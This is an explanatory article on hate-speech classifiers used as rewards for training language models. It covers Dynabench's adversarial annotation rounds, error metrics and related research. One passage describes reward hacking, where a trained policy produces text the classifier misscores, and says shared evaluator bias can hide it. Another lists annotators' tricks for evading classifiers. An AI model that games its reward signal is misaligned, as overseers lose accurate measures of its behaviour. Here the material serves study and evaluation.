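# Hate-speech classifiers as reward signals for language models: adversarial training rounds, dataset shift and reliability

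## Background: how a moderation tool became a training target

A hate-speech classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be hateful. Publishers and researchers first used such models on comments written by people, to decide which ones to hide or pass to a moderator. Since about 2022, developers have also used the same classifiers to train language models. They run the classifier on text the language model has written, then train the model towards text that the classifier rates as less likely to be hateful.

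The history of Perspective API covers most of the gradual shift from moderation tool to training target. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has scored short texts between 0 and 1 for "toxicity" since 2017. It will operate until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists only uses that involve human conversation: feedback to commenters, help for moderators and filters for readers. Demand was high. Germany passed a law in 2017 that required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak.

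Language-model researchers then started using Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter a language model's training data, and in 61 they used it to grade language models or test them for weaknesses. Researchers who think a score is good enough for grading models will probably think it is good enough for training them too.

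### Hate speech and toxicity

People often use these two words as if they meant the same thing, and the names of the tools don't help.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) defines hate as abusive speech that targets a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. This definition is especially important because the paper's labels were used to train the Dynabench classifier, the one that developers have most prominently reused as a reward. The classifier is named after the web platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) set up in *Dynabench*, where people write texts that a model will misjudge but another person will not.

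Toxicity is broader than hate speech. Jigsaw's definition covers any rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, whoever the target is. "You make me sick" is toxic but not hate speech, and *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses it as an example of abuse against an individual that a hate-speech classifier should let through. Adding the name of a protected group after "You" makes it hate speech. Most hate speech is presumably also toxic, though Vidgen and colleagues count implicit and subtle abuse as hate too, and some of that is polite on the surface.

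Both definitions involve debatable choices. The guidelines behind the Dynabench labels exclude men, white people and heterosexuals as targets of hate. Jigsaw's published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its annotation scheme accepted either condition alone. They also doubt that toxic comments make people leave, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

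The same mix-up appears in software. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the code to run them, offers a ready-made "toxicity" measurement that runs the Dynabench classifier by default. Its *Measurement Card for Toxicity* quotes the definition of hate, but anyone who reads only the measurement's name will expect it to catch rudeness in general, which the Dynabench annotators were not asked to label.

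### From text to decision

The Dynabench classifier is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a general language model. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) pretrained the model on more than 160 gigabytes of English text by hiding a random sample of the words and having the model predict them. Pretraining uses no hate-speech labels. To fine-tune the model, developers then add a small layer on top, called the classification head, and train the model on texts that people have labelled.

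After that, a text goes in and two numbers come out, one for "hate" and one for "not hate". Hugging Face's *RoBERTa* documentation describes these numbers, the logits, as scores before softmax. Softmax is the formula that turns them into probabilities. With *h* for the hate logit and *n* for the other:

P(hate) = e^h / (e^h + e^n)

If a text gets logits of −1 for "hate" and 2 for "not hate", the formula gives probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.95. Adding five to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between the logits. That gap can keep growing after the probability is close to 1. Doubling it from 6 to 12 only moves the probability of "not hate" from 0.998 to 0.99999.

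To turn a classifier's probability into a moderation decision, somebody has to choose a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to picking the label with the higher logit. Other thresholds are common, and Hartmann and colleagues found that studies often don't report which one they used.

The classifier scores only the text, with no information about who is speaking or to whom, so a slur gets the same score whether an attacker uses it or a member of the targeted group reclaims it.

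### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier marks as hate. A false negative is a hateful text that it marks as harmless. Take ten texts and an imaginary classifier with a threshold of 0.5:

| Text | Correct label | P(hate) | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open insult to immigrants | hate | 0.97 | hate | true positive |
| A threat against a religious minority | hate | 0.91 | hate | true positive |
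| A politely worded sneer at disabled people | hate | 0.22 | not hate | false negative |
| A reply that quotes a slur to condemn it | not hate | 0.83 | hate | false positive |
| "You make me sick" | not hate | 0.64 | hate | false positive |
| "I love immigrants" | not hate | 0.31 | not hate | true negative |
| "I really can't stand cauliflower" | not hate | 0.08 | not hate | true negative |
| A complaint about a late train | not hate | 0.04 | not hate | true negative |
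| A football result | not hate | 0.01 | not hate | true negative |
| A weather forecast | not hate | 0.01 | not hate | true negative |

Precision is the share of the classifier's "hate" decisions that are correct, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful texts that it catches, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.57. The same calculations for "not hate" give a precision of 5/6, a recall of 5/7 and an F1 of 0.77. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.67.

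The classifier's accuracy, the share of answers it gets right, is 7 out of 10, but a program that always answered "not hate" would match it. That program's F1 for hate is zero, and its macro F1 drops to 0.41. Hate is rare in most real text, so a classifier can miss it and still have high accuracy.

Raising the threshold can reduce false positives, but it can also make the classifier miss more hate speech. At 0.9, both false positives disappear and recall stays at 0.67. At 0.2, the classifier also catches the polite sneer, so recall reaches 1, but it flags "I love immigrants" as well. A publisher can choose the threshold that suits its readers, but a developer who uses the raw score as a reward cannot, because training responds to the whole range of the score.

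### Two test sets and a disputed number

Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck, a suite of 29 functional tests with 3,728 short labelled entries, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not. Eighteen of the tests each cover one way of expressing hate, and the other eleven cover harmless text that resembles it, such as a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it.

*RealToxicityPrompts* is a dataset for eliciting toxic text from language models rather than for testing classifiers. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each in half. A language model completes the first half, and a classifier scores what the model adds.

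Researchers disagree about how to read a Perspective score. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model, and they call a prompt toxic above 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not, a balance no real stream of text has. Suppose 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of toxicity in that balanced set. Where only one text in twenty is toxic, Bayes' rule turns the same score into a chance of about 11 percent. The score can therefore be a sound probability for Jigsaw's calibration data and still greatly overstate the chance of toxicity in text where toxicity is rarer.

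### Training by reward

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each position. When the model is trained by reward, it is called the policy. The policy writes a continuation of a prompt, and some procedure assigns that continuation a single number, the reward. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* takes its prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and its reward from the Dynabench classifier. The policy's only feedback is the reward, with no explanation of what was wrong with a sentence and no corrected version.

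PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is the algorithm that turns those numbers into changes in the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to text, it works in rounds:

1. The policy writes a batch of continuations and the classifier scores them.
2. The algorithm compares each score with an estimate of what the policy could have expected. The difference is the advantage.
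3. Tokens with a positive advantage become likelier, and tokens with a negative one become less likely.
4. The updated policy writes the next batch.

In the third step, PPO discourages large changes to the policy by removing the incentive to push the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 at the start of a round, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain in that round. Schulman and colleagues found that updates could be destructively large without such a limit.

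The brake limits the speed of travel, though, and not the distance. Ten rounds at 20 percent each would take the same token from 0.10 to about 0.62. So developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from the original model. They keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference, and subtract something from the reward of each continuation:

adjusted reward = reward − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference)

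The average of that logarithm over the policy's own continuations is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. If a continuation has become four times as likely as it used to be, the logarithm is about 1.4, and with β at 0.2 the penalty is about 0.28. β sets the weight of this penalty relative to the classifier's score. When β is zero, only the classifier's score counts, and when β is very large, the policy hardly changes and training achieves little.

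Schulman and colleagues' paper also contains a KL penalty, which is often confused with the one used in language-model training. The paper's penalty also slows changes to the policy, but it measures distance from the policy just before the latest update, whereas the language-model penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of training.

The KL penalty is needed because the reward measures only a small part of what makes text good. A hate-speech classifier can give a high "not hate" score to a bland sentence that ignores the prompt as easily as to a thoughtful answer. Fluency and relevance come from the original model, and the penalty keeps the policy close to that model.

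### From label to judge

Annotators label texts, and developers train a classifier on the labels. The classifier's output then serves as the reward for training a language model, and a human or automatic judge assesses the result. Each step receives only the output of the one before it, so the classifier is trained without any record of the annotators' doubts, and the language model is trained on the classifier's scores without access to the original labels.

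Vidgen and colleagues note that in older training data some identity terms, such as "gay", appear far more often in toxic texts than elsewhere, and that classifiers come to treat the word as a sign of abuse. On a comment site this produces false positives, but a moderator can review the comments and restore them. When the same classifier supplies the reward, continuations that contain the word tend to earn a slightly lower reward, even when they are kind, and the policy can learn to avoid the subject. A false negative instead gives the policy a good reward for a hateful sentence.

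Training also changes how often the classifier's errors occur. A moderation tool scores whatever people write, so a rare mistake stays rare. Training a language model to score well makes it produce more high-scoring text, which can include text that the classifier scored highly by mistake, a problem known as reward hacking.

Evaluation is the last chance to notice that a model has learned a classifier's bias. If the classifier used to evaluate the model has the same bias as the one that supplied the reward, or is the same classifier, a model that has stopped mentioning gay people will look like a success. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity for Perspective, which researchers used to label data, filter training text and grade the resulting models. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors scored well on tests built from its scores, because the tests contained the same errors.

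## The four adversarial rounds behind the Dynabench classifier

Researchers were using human attacks to improve abuse classifiers before Dynabench. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers for offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, then retrained the classifier on them. They ran this cycle three times, with 1,000 messages each time. Vidgen and colleagues also wanted false positives, so their annotators wrote harmless texts that the classifier would label as hate, as well as offensive ones it would miss.

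Twenty people were hired and trained to produce the dataset, because online hate seemed too complex for crowdsourcing. Ten worked for twelve weeks and ten joined for the final four, between September 2020 and January 2021. Sixty percent were British, 70 percent were white, and more than half had been targets of online abuse. They produced 41,255 English texts, of which 54 percent are hateful. All of the texts are synthetic, meaning that none was copied from a post on the internet.

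### Rounds 0 and 1: public data and a free attack

Round 0 is the researchers' name for existing data, which they pooled from 11 public English datasets with 468,928 entries in all. They replaced usernames and links with placeholders, then fine-tuned the base version of RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters, on the result to produce M1, the first target model. All later models used the same architecture.

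About 22 percent of the round 0 entries carry a label for hate or toxicity. Each of the 11 datasets had its own definitions, some of which included plain rudeness. Vidgen and colleagues applied their own definition of hate only from round 1 onwards, but round 0 stayed in the training data of every later target model. So the Dynabench classifier learned partly from toxicity labels, though the Dynabench annotators never applied any.

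In round 1, the annotators typed texts into the Dynabench website and immediately saw M1's prediction. They had loose instructions to trick the model, using their own creativity and any weaknesses they noticed. One other annotator checked each entry. Expert annotators then reviewed the 1,011 entries that a checker had marked as incorrect, threw out 385, and settled the label or adjusted the wording of the rest.

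That left 11,157 texts, 65 percent of them hateful. They are the roughest part of the dataset, because annotators did not record which group a hateful text attacked or how, and some texts appear more than once. *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) reports that all duplicates in the collection come from round 1, either because one annotator entered the same text repeatedly or because two people came up with the same one. The version of the data used for the published results still contains them.

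### Round 2: a list of tricks, and perturbations

To train M2, the researchers added the round 1 training texts to the round 0 data. The 9,000 new texts would have had little effect among 470,000 old ones, so the researchers upsampled them, meaning they included several copies of each. They tried from 1 to 100 copies and got the best result with five.

Annotators attacking M2 had more guidance. They worked from a list of 22 "pivots", or tricks to try, based on earlier research on how hate-speech classifiers fail. Ten were ways to hide hate, such as asking a rhetorical question, misspelling a slur, or building an insult around the word "love". The other twelve were ways to write something harmless that a classifier might flag, such as quoting hate to condemn it, swearing without attacking anybody, insulting one individual, or complaining about an animal or an institution. Another was to use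 identity words in a different sense, as in "the black cat down the road really ruins the neighbourhood".

Half of the 9,996 texts in round 2 are original attacks. The other half are perturbations, which are copies of the originals with small edits that flip the correct label. An annotator could change the target (from black people to the local council), reverse the sentiment, negate the claim, or put the hateful sentence in quotation marks and comment on it. The authors asked for edits that were realistic, varied, as small as possible, and clearly enough to flip the label.

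For example, an original might claim that Muslims are a threat to the UK, and its perturbation might insert "not". Both texts contain "Muslims" and "threat", but only the original is hateful. Across a collection of such pairs, any word that the edit leaves unchanged appears equally often under both labels, so a classifier can't rely on that word alone and has to use the part that changed. This directly counters the bias against identity terms that classifiers learned from older datasets. Kiela and colleagues add that, with so few annotators, a classifier could overfit to their habits without the perturbations.

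Annotators wrote the perturbations offline, without feedback from the model, so they could not keep revising a text until the classifier got it wrong. About 15,000 of the 41,255 texts are therefore not strictly adversarial. Eighteen perturbations kept the original label by mistake. The authors noticed this only after finishing the paper and left them in the data.

Validation became stricter. Three to five other annotators checked each original text that had fooled the model, and one checked each perturbation. They could accept the label, reject it, or flag the text as unrealistic or as the wrong type of hate. An expert reviewed original texts that received two objections and perturbations that received one, for a total of 760 cases.

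The checks found two problems. Some annotators had filled in templates, repeating the same insult with a different group each time. This let them cover many groups quickly and make full use of any weakness they had found. But a classifier easily learns a pattern that repeats dozens of times, and learns little else from it, so the authors banned templates. Other annotators had tried so hard to fit their assigned pivot that the result no longer resembled anything a person would post, so the authors rewrote the guidelines to stress realism.

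### Rounds 3 and 4: starting from real hate

To build M3, Vidgen and colleagues added the round 2 data to M2's training set, and this time the best multiple was one hundred. In round 3, annotators had to find real hateful content online and use it as inspiration, changing it substantially in at least one way before showing it to the model. In round 4 they did the same against M4, but each annotator also focused on a particular group, such as Muslims, women or Jewish people. They read forums hostile to that group to find the most difficult material, and also looked for harmless text that would be hard to classify, such as neutral discussion of the group. Each round produced about 10,000 texts, again half originals and half perturbations, under the same validation rules as round 2.

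Real-world material was harder for people to label too. The authors measured agreement between the checkers with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.815 in round 2, then fell to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, where the checkers disagreed nearly half as often as people labelling at random would.

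One cause of the disagreement is probably the growing share of "animosity", meaning implicit or subtle abuse, which rose from 15 percent of the hateful texts in round 2 to 24 percent in round 3 and 29 percent in round 4. *Learning from the Worst* notes that people tend to disagree about animosity more than about other types of hate. An alpha around 0.5 is also ordinary in this field, and the paper cites a well-known dataset of personal attacks with an alpha of 0.45. Because the calculation counts every flag as a rejection, some of the disagreement is about whether a text was realistic or which type of hate it contained, rather than whether it was hateful.

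### Which texts count most in M4

M4's training data consist of everything that went into M3 plus a single copy of round 3. The authors had tried multiples of round 3 up to 200, and one copy worked best. Each dynamic round contributed 80 percent of its texts to training, with the rest split evenly between tuning and testing. If all of round 0 went in, the mixture looks like this:

| Source | Texts used for training | Copies of each | Share of M4's training data |
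|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 468,928 | 1 | 35% |
| Round 1 | about 8,900 | 5 | 3% |
| Round 2 | about 8,000 | 100 | 61% |
| Round 3 | about 8,000 | 1 | under 1% |

About three fifths of M4's training data consists of 8,000 texts, repeated. They come from the round with the list of tricks, the templates and the complaints about realism, although the checkers also agreed most in that round. Texts modelled on real hate make up less than one percent of the training data.

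The exact multiples may not matter much. The paper reports that performance rarely varied by much more than 5 percent during these searches, so a factor of 20 might have worked almost as well as 100. Upsampling itself did help, since M3 scored about two points higher on the round 3 test than a model trained on the same data without extra copies.

### How often annotators fooled the classifier

The error rate of a target model is the share of the texts written in its round that it misclassified. It fell from 54.7 percent for M1 to 27.7 percent for M4:

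| Target model | All texts | Not hate | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (round 1) | 54.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| M2 (round 2) | 34.3% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| M3 (round 3) | 27.8% | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| M4 (round 4) | 27.7% | 23.7% | 31.7% |

Anyone who checks these figures against the running text of *Learning from the Worst* will find the last two columns swapped. In the text, the authors write that M1 misclassified 64.6 percent of hate and 49.2 percent of non-hate, and they swap M4's rates in the same way. Their table has them the other way round. The size of the two classes in round 1 shows which version is right, because the two rates have to average out to the total:

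(7,197 × 49.2% + 3,960 × 64.6%) / 11,157 = 54.7%

The rates given in the text would make the total 59.1 percent, so the table is correct for round 1. The same check can't show which version is right for round 4, because that round has equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. But the paper also gives M4's error rate for each type of hate, and weighting those rates by the number of texts of each type gives 31.8 percent, which again fits the table.

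The correction matters because missed hate is the most important error if a developer later uses M4 as a reward. The text implies that M4 is more likely to flag harmless material than to miss hate, but according to the table, missed hate is its more common error.

The table also shows that nearly all of the improvement after round 2 was on harmless texts. Annotators got hateful texts past M2 about 30 percent of the time and past M4 about 32 percent of the time. The models may still have improved on hateful texts, since the annotators were getting better at their job and moving towards subtler material. Vidgen and colleagues argue that, for this reason, the falling error rate understates how much the models improved.

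The paper's error rates mix live attacks with perturbations, which are edits that annotators made without feedback, and the paper doesn't discuss how this affects the results. The rates for the separate rounds average out to the overall figure of 36.6 percent only if every perturbation counts as an entry. Round 1 was all live attacks, while half of each later round was perturbations. Some of the drop from 54.7 to 34.3 percent could come from that change, though perturbations might equally be harder for the model than live attacks. Kiela and colleagues give a rate of 43.9 percent for the same 41,255 texts. They counted only errors that a human had validated, which ought to lower the rate, so the two calculations must also differ in some other way.

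A low error rate also depends on what the annotators think of trying. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran three more rounds in which every text had to contain an emoji. Their first target model had already been trained on rounds 0 to 4, but annotators still fooled it more than 60 percent of the time, a higher rate than for M1. Retraining on about 2,000 emoji texts cut the rate by 24 percentage points, and a second round of retraining cut it by only one more.

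### Subtle hate and praise for hateful causes

The target models missed some types of hate much more often than others. Averaged over rounds 2 to 4, they missed 18 percent of threats, 25 percent of dehumanising texts (those describing people as insects or germs, for example), 28 percent of direct insults and attacks, and 46 percent of animosity. They did worst on support for hateful entities (texts that glorify or justify a hateful organisation, person or event), missing 55 percent. That figure is much less certain because it comes from only 207 texts, compared with 3,439 for animosity.

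It makes sense that these two would be the hardest. A threat usually contains a violent verb next to the name of a group, but praise for a hateful movement may not mention the victims at all, so the reader has to know what the movement did. Adversarial training didn't obviously fix this. The miss rate for animosity was 40 percent in round 2, 54 percent in round 3 and 45 percent in round 4.

The data also cover some groups much better than others. The annotators worked from a list of priority identities. The most common targets in the finished dataset are black people, with 2,278 texts, and women, with 2,192, while 575 texts target disabled people and 410 target Arabs.

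### Scores on the four test sets

Error rates compare different models on different texts, so the researchers set aside a tenth of each round as a test set to compare the models on the same texts. At first, every annotator's writing appeared in both the training and the test data, and the scores were high. In round 2, they found that performance "dropped substantially" when they held some annotators out of training altogether, although they don't say by how much. The classifier had evidently learned something about how particular people write. From then on, about half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

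The other half still came from familiar annotators, so the scores below probably flatter the models to some extent. Each is a macro F1, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five training runs:

| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| M2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| M3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| M4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

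M1 scores 44.8 on the round 1 test, which is worse than guessing, as expected for texts that annotators wrote specifically to fool it. The jump to 90.2 with M2 therefore overstates the improvement, also because M2 had trained on texts of the same kind, often by the same people.

On texts from the later rounds, M2 was no better than M1. It scored three points lower on the round 3 test, and the two were effectively tied on the round 4 test. Vidgen and colleagues mention that M1 beat M2 there, but the margin was 0.04 points and M2's score varied by 1.6 points between training runs. M2 most likely did poorly because it had started to label too many texts as hateful. Round 1 was 65 percent hate and had no perturbations to teach it that a sentence with the same words could be harmless. A model trained on round 1 alone scored just 47.7 on the round 3 test.

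Most of the improvement came from round 2. M3, the first target model to train on it, gained about 14 points over M2 on each of the round 3 and round 4 tests. Another comparison model, trained only on the 8,000 or so texts of round 2, scored 77.4 on the round 3 test and 74.9 on the round 4 test, about the same as M3, which also trained on 470,000 public entries. Round 2 introduced perturbations, the list of tricks and live attacks on a better model at the same time, so these scores can't separate their effects. Other researchers have since run the controlled experiments needed to do that.

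The gains nearly stopped after M3. M4 was about a point better than M3 on three of the four tests and a point worse on the other. M4 still misclassifies roughly one in four of the round 4 texts.

All four target models were versions of RoBERTa. Kiela and colleagues warn that data collected against a single model can depend heavily on that model's particular weaknesses, and they suggest having annotators attack several architectures at once. Vidgen and colleagues list other architectures as future work.

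### HateCheck, and how independent it was

The researchers tested their models on HateCheck because their own annotators had not written it. Accuracy rose from 60 percent for M1 to 95 percent for M4. Perspective, the best system that Röttger and colleagues had tested, reached 77 percent. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) still uses HateCheck, applying it to language models that serve as hate-speech classifiers.

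M4 was also about equally accurate on hateful and harmless texts, classifying 95 and 93 percent of them correctly, while Perspective classified 90 and 48 percent correctly. Perspective was especially inaccurate on negated hate, with 3.8 percent correct, and on replies that quote or mention hate to condemn it, with 16 to 18 percent correct.

Other researchers have reproduced M4's result. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) reports 95.6 percent accuracy for Facebook's RoBERTa hate-speech model, with a precision of 96.3 percent and a recall of 97.3 percent. Perspective's accuracy was only 57.8 percent because it missed most of the hate in that test. The gap between Perspective's 57.8 and 77 percent is probably due to a different threshold or version, and is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison with M4.

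Vidgen and colleagues themselves raise a more serious doubt, that HateCheck may not be truly independent of the training data. The pivots they gave annotators in round 2 exploit many of the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests. The two projects ran at about the same time, and Vidgen and Waseem worked on both. Vidgen and colleagues found no exact matches between the two sets of texts, and only 21 matches when they ignored capital letters and punctuation. But the main worry is that a classifier can practise on negation and counter speech without seeing any sentence from the test.

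M2's scores give some idea of how much this matters, because M2 was trained before the pivots existed. It classified 91 percent of HateCheck's hateful texts and 67 percent of its harmless texts correctly, or about 84 percent overall. So roughly 24 of the 35 points between M1 and M4 can't be due to the pivots. The remaining 11 points could be. Most of them come from harmless texts, where accuracy rose from 67 to 93 percent, and 12 of the 22 pivots were about harmless texts. HateCheck is therefore weak evidence of improvement on harmless texts, though the improvement may well be real.

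The paper adds that HateCheck has only "negative predictive power". A classifier that fails a test has the weakness the test targets, but because the texts are short and simple, passing shows only that the classifier avoided that weakness on easy examples.

### What "r4-target" means

Developers who use the Dynabench classifier, for moderation or as a reward, download it under the name roberta-hate-speech-dynabench-r4-target. This is M4, the model that annotators attacked in round 4. Its training data stop at round 3, despite the "r4" in its name.

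The model card, *LFTW R4 Target* by Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, identifies the checkpoint only as the "R4 Target model" of their paper and doesn't list its training data. In the paper, however, "R4 Target" is another name for M4, which they trained on M3's training set plus the round 3 data, according to the appendix. Other checkpoints follow the same naming pattern, such as Meta's *roberta-hate-speech-dynabench-r3-target* (2022). Kirk and colleagues kept the convention when they continued the project. Their "R5-T" is the model that annotators attacked in round 5, and it was trained on rounds 0 to 4.

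Even specialists misread the names. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, describe the four released checkpoints as models fine-tuned on four consecutive Dynabench rounds. But they also tested all four on a sample of 4,120 Dynabench texts, and their own results fit the other reading. The table compares their macro F1 scores with the average of each target model's four test scores in the original paper:

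| Checkpoint | Target model | Trained on rounds | Average in the original paper | Score in *Hatevolution* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1-target | M1 | 0 | 57 | 58 |
| r2-target | M2 | 0 and 1 | 70 | 70 |
| r3-target | M3 | 0 to 2 | 80 | 81 |
| r4-target | M4 | 0 to 3 | 80 | 81 |

If r1-target had trained on round 1, it should have scored about 70, as M2 did. Its score of 58 is consistent with training on public data alone. M3 and M4 scored nearly the same, so we can't use scores to distinguish r3-target from r4-target. For those two, the evidence is the paper and the naming convention.

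Leaving round 4 out of the training data probably made little difference to M4's performance. The authors trained one comparison model on all of rounds 0 to 4, without upsampling, and it scored 72.9 on the round 4 test, three points below M4. The omission also lets developers test M4 on all 10,152 round 4 texts, including those the published dataset assigns to its training split, which make up most of the round. M4 will score lower on these texts than on ordinary text because annotators wrote half of them to try to fool it.

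## Whether adversarial rounds make a classifier more reliable

M4 beat M1 on every test set, but it had also trained on about 25,000 more texts, and extra data usually helps. To find out whether the attacks themselves helped, researchers need to compare M4 with a classifier trained on the same number of texts by people who weren't trying to fool a model. Vidgen and colleagues didn't collect such texts. Other researchers have run that comparison, mostly on language tasks unrelated to hate speech.

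### Why attacking a model might help or hurt

A classifier already gets most examples in an ordinary sample of text right, whereas people trying to fool it have to find examples it gets wrong. Dinan and colleagues compared 100 ordinary offensive messages with 100 collected from people trying to fool a classifier. Profanity appeared in 13 of the ordinary messages and none of the adversarial ones. Negation appeared in 12 ordinary messages and 23 adversarial ones, and figurative language in 11 and 19. A classifier trained only on the ordinary messages therefore sees less of the abuse that contains no obvious keyword.

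One objection to adversarial rounds is that annotators end up studying the model instead of the task. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) describe earlier critics' worry that the dataset fills up with oddities that happen to fool one model and loses the easier cases that any classifier needs. There is some evidence that the oddities are specific to the model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that test sets written against one model lowered every model's score, but that model's disproportionately.

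Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, considered a model in the loop obviously useful for testing but less clearly useful for training. They advised mixing adversarial and ordinary data and testing on both.

### What happens on ordinary text

The cleanest test comes from question answering, where a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool the model BERT, another wrote questions to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three used the same pool of Wikipedia passages and earned a base pay of 75 cents per five questions. The first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their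 pay.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the passages where somebody had fooled BERT. The "fooled" set contains only questions that fooled the model. The "random" set contains questions by the same group, chosen regardless of whether they fooled it. The ordinary set contains questions by the workers who wrote without a model. Each set has the same number of questions per passage, so differences in the results should come from how people wrote the questions.

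The table gives some of the results for RoBERTa, in a larger version than the one behind the Dynabench classifier. The scores are exact match, the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to the correct one. The first two tests are adversarial sets from earlier work, and the other four are among 12 outside datasets:

| Training questions | Built to fool RoBERTa | Built to fool BERT | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA | DROP |
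|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 20.0 | 66.4 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 24.4 |
| Adversarial, random | 21.3 | 31.3 | 65.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 38.1 |
| Adversarial, fooled | 21.9 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 34.1 |

Training on successful attacks improved RoBERTa on three adversarial test sets by 6.2 to 9.3 points according to the paper's text, though its table puts the largest gain at 10.2. The same training made RoBERTa worse on 11 of the 12 outside datasets, by 1.3 to 10.2 points. The exception was DROP, which is itself an adversarial dataset. BERT did significantly worse on 9 of the 12, by more than 10 points on six of them.

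One possible reason is that the workers, who were paid per error, learned to ask less often about dates and names, which BERT was probably good at. The critics had predicted this. In held-out samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the questions written without a model began with "when", compared with 50 of those that successfully attacked BERT. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 159.

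With the random set, RoBERTa kept nearly all of its gains on adversarial tests and lost less on most of the outside datasets. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. This is mildly encouraging for the Dynabench data, because Vidgen and colleagues kept texts whether or not they had fooled the target model.

Adding 23,100 existing questions to each training set also helped. The random set still gave RoBERTa a 7-to-9-point advantage on adversarial tests. The ordinary set stayed ahead on 9 of the 12 outside datasets, but by less than 3 points on 7 of those 9.

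Dinan and colleagues found a similar trade-off for offensive language. They trained one model on 2,400 ordinary offensive messages and another on 2,400 adversarial ones. Both training sets also included harmless chat and an existing set of Wikipedia comments. On adversarial messages, the adversarial model's F1 for offensive text was 68, against 42 for the ordinary model. On the Wikipedia comments, its F1 was 78, against 82 for the ordinary model. Its recall on those comments was higher (86 percent against 82), but its precision was lower (71 percent against 82). It flagged too many harmless comments, probably because every attack it trained on was offensive. Vidgen and colleagues' harmless attacks and label-flipping perturbations are a sensible remedy for this fault.

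### Whether more rounds help

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, and the benefit might take more rounds to appear. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their task was natural language inference, where a model reads a passage and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. They used only ten passages so that a model could improve quickly from one round to the next.

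In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences under each of three conditions: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Nobody could take part in more than one condition. For the final test, the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 examples about the same ten passages without using a model.

Training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but that accuracy then levelled off. After twenty rounds, the model trained on the updated-model data made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4 percent, which implies about 79 percent for the ordinary-data model. The model trained on fixed-model data scored between the two. People scored 93.2 percent. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but the paper concludes that adversarial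 examples were still better value because ordinary data had stopped helping.

The advantage also carried over to ALBERT, a model that had played no part in the collection. ALBERT made about 16 percent fewer errors with the updated-model data than with ordinary data, so the workers had found more than weaknesses specific to RoBERTa.

Twenty rounds of attacks improved the model's performance on those ten passages but did not make it noticeably better at inference in general. On two outside test sets, the models from all three conditions did about as well as each other and as the model they had started from.

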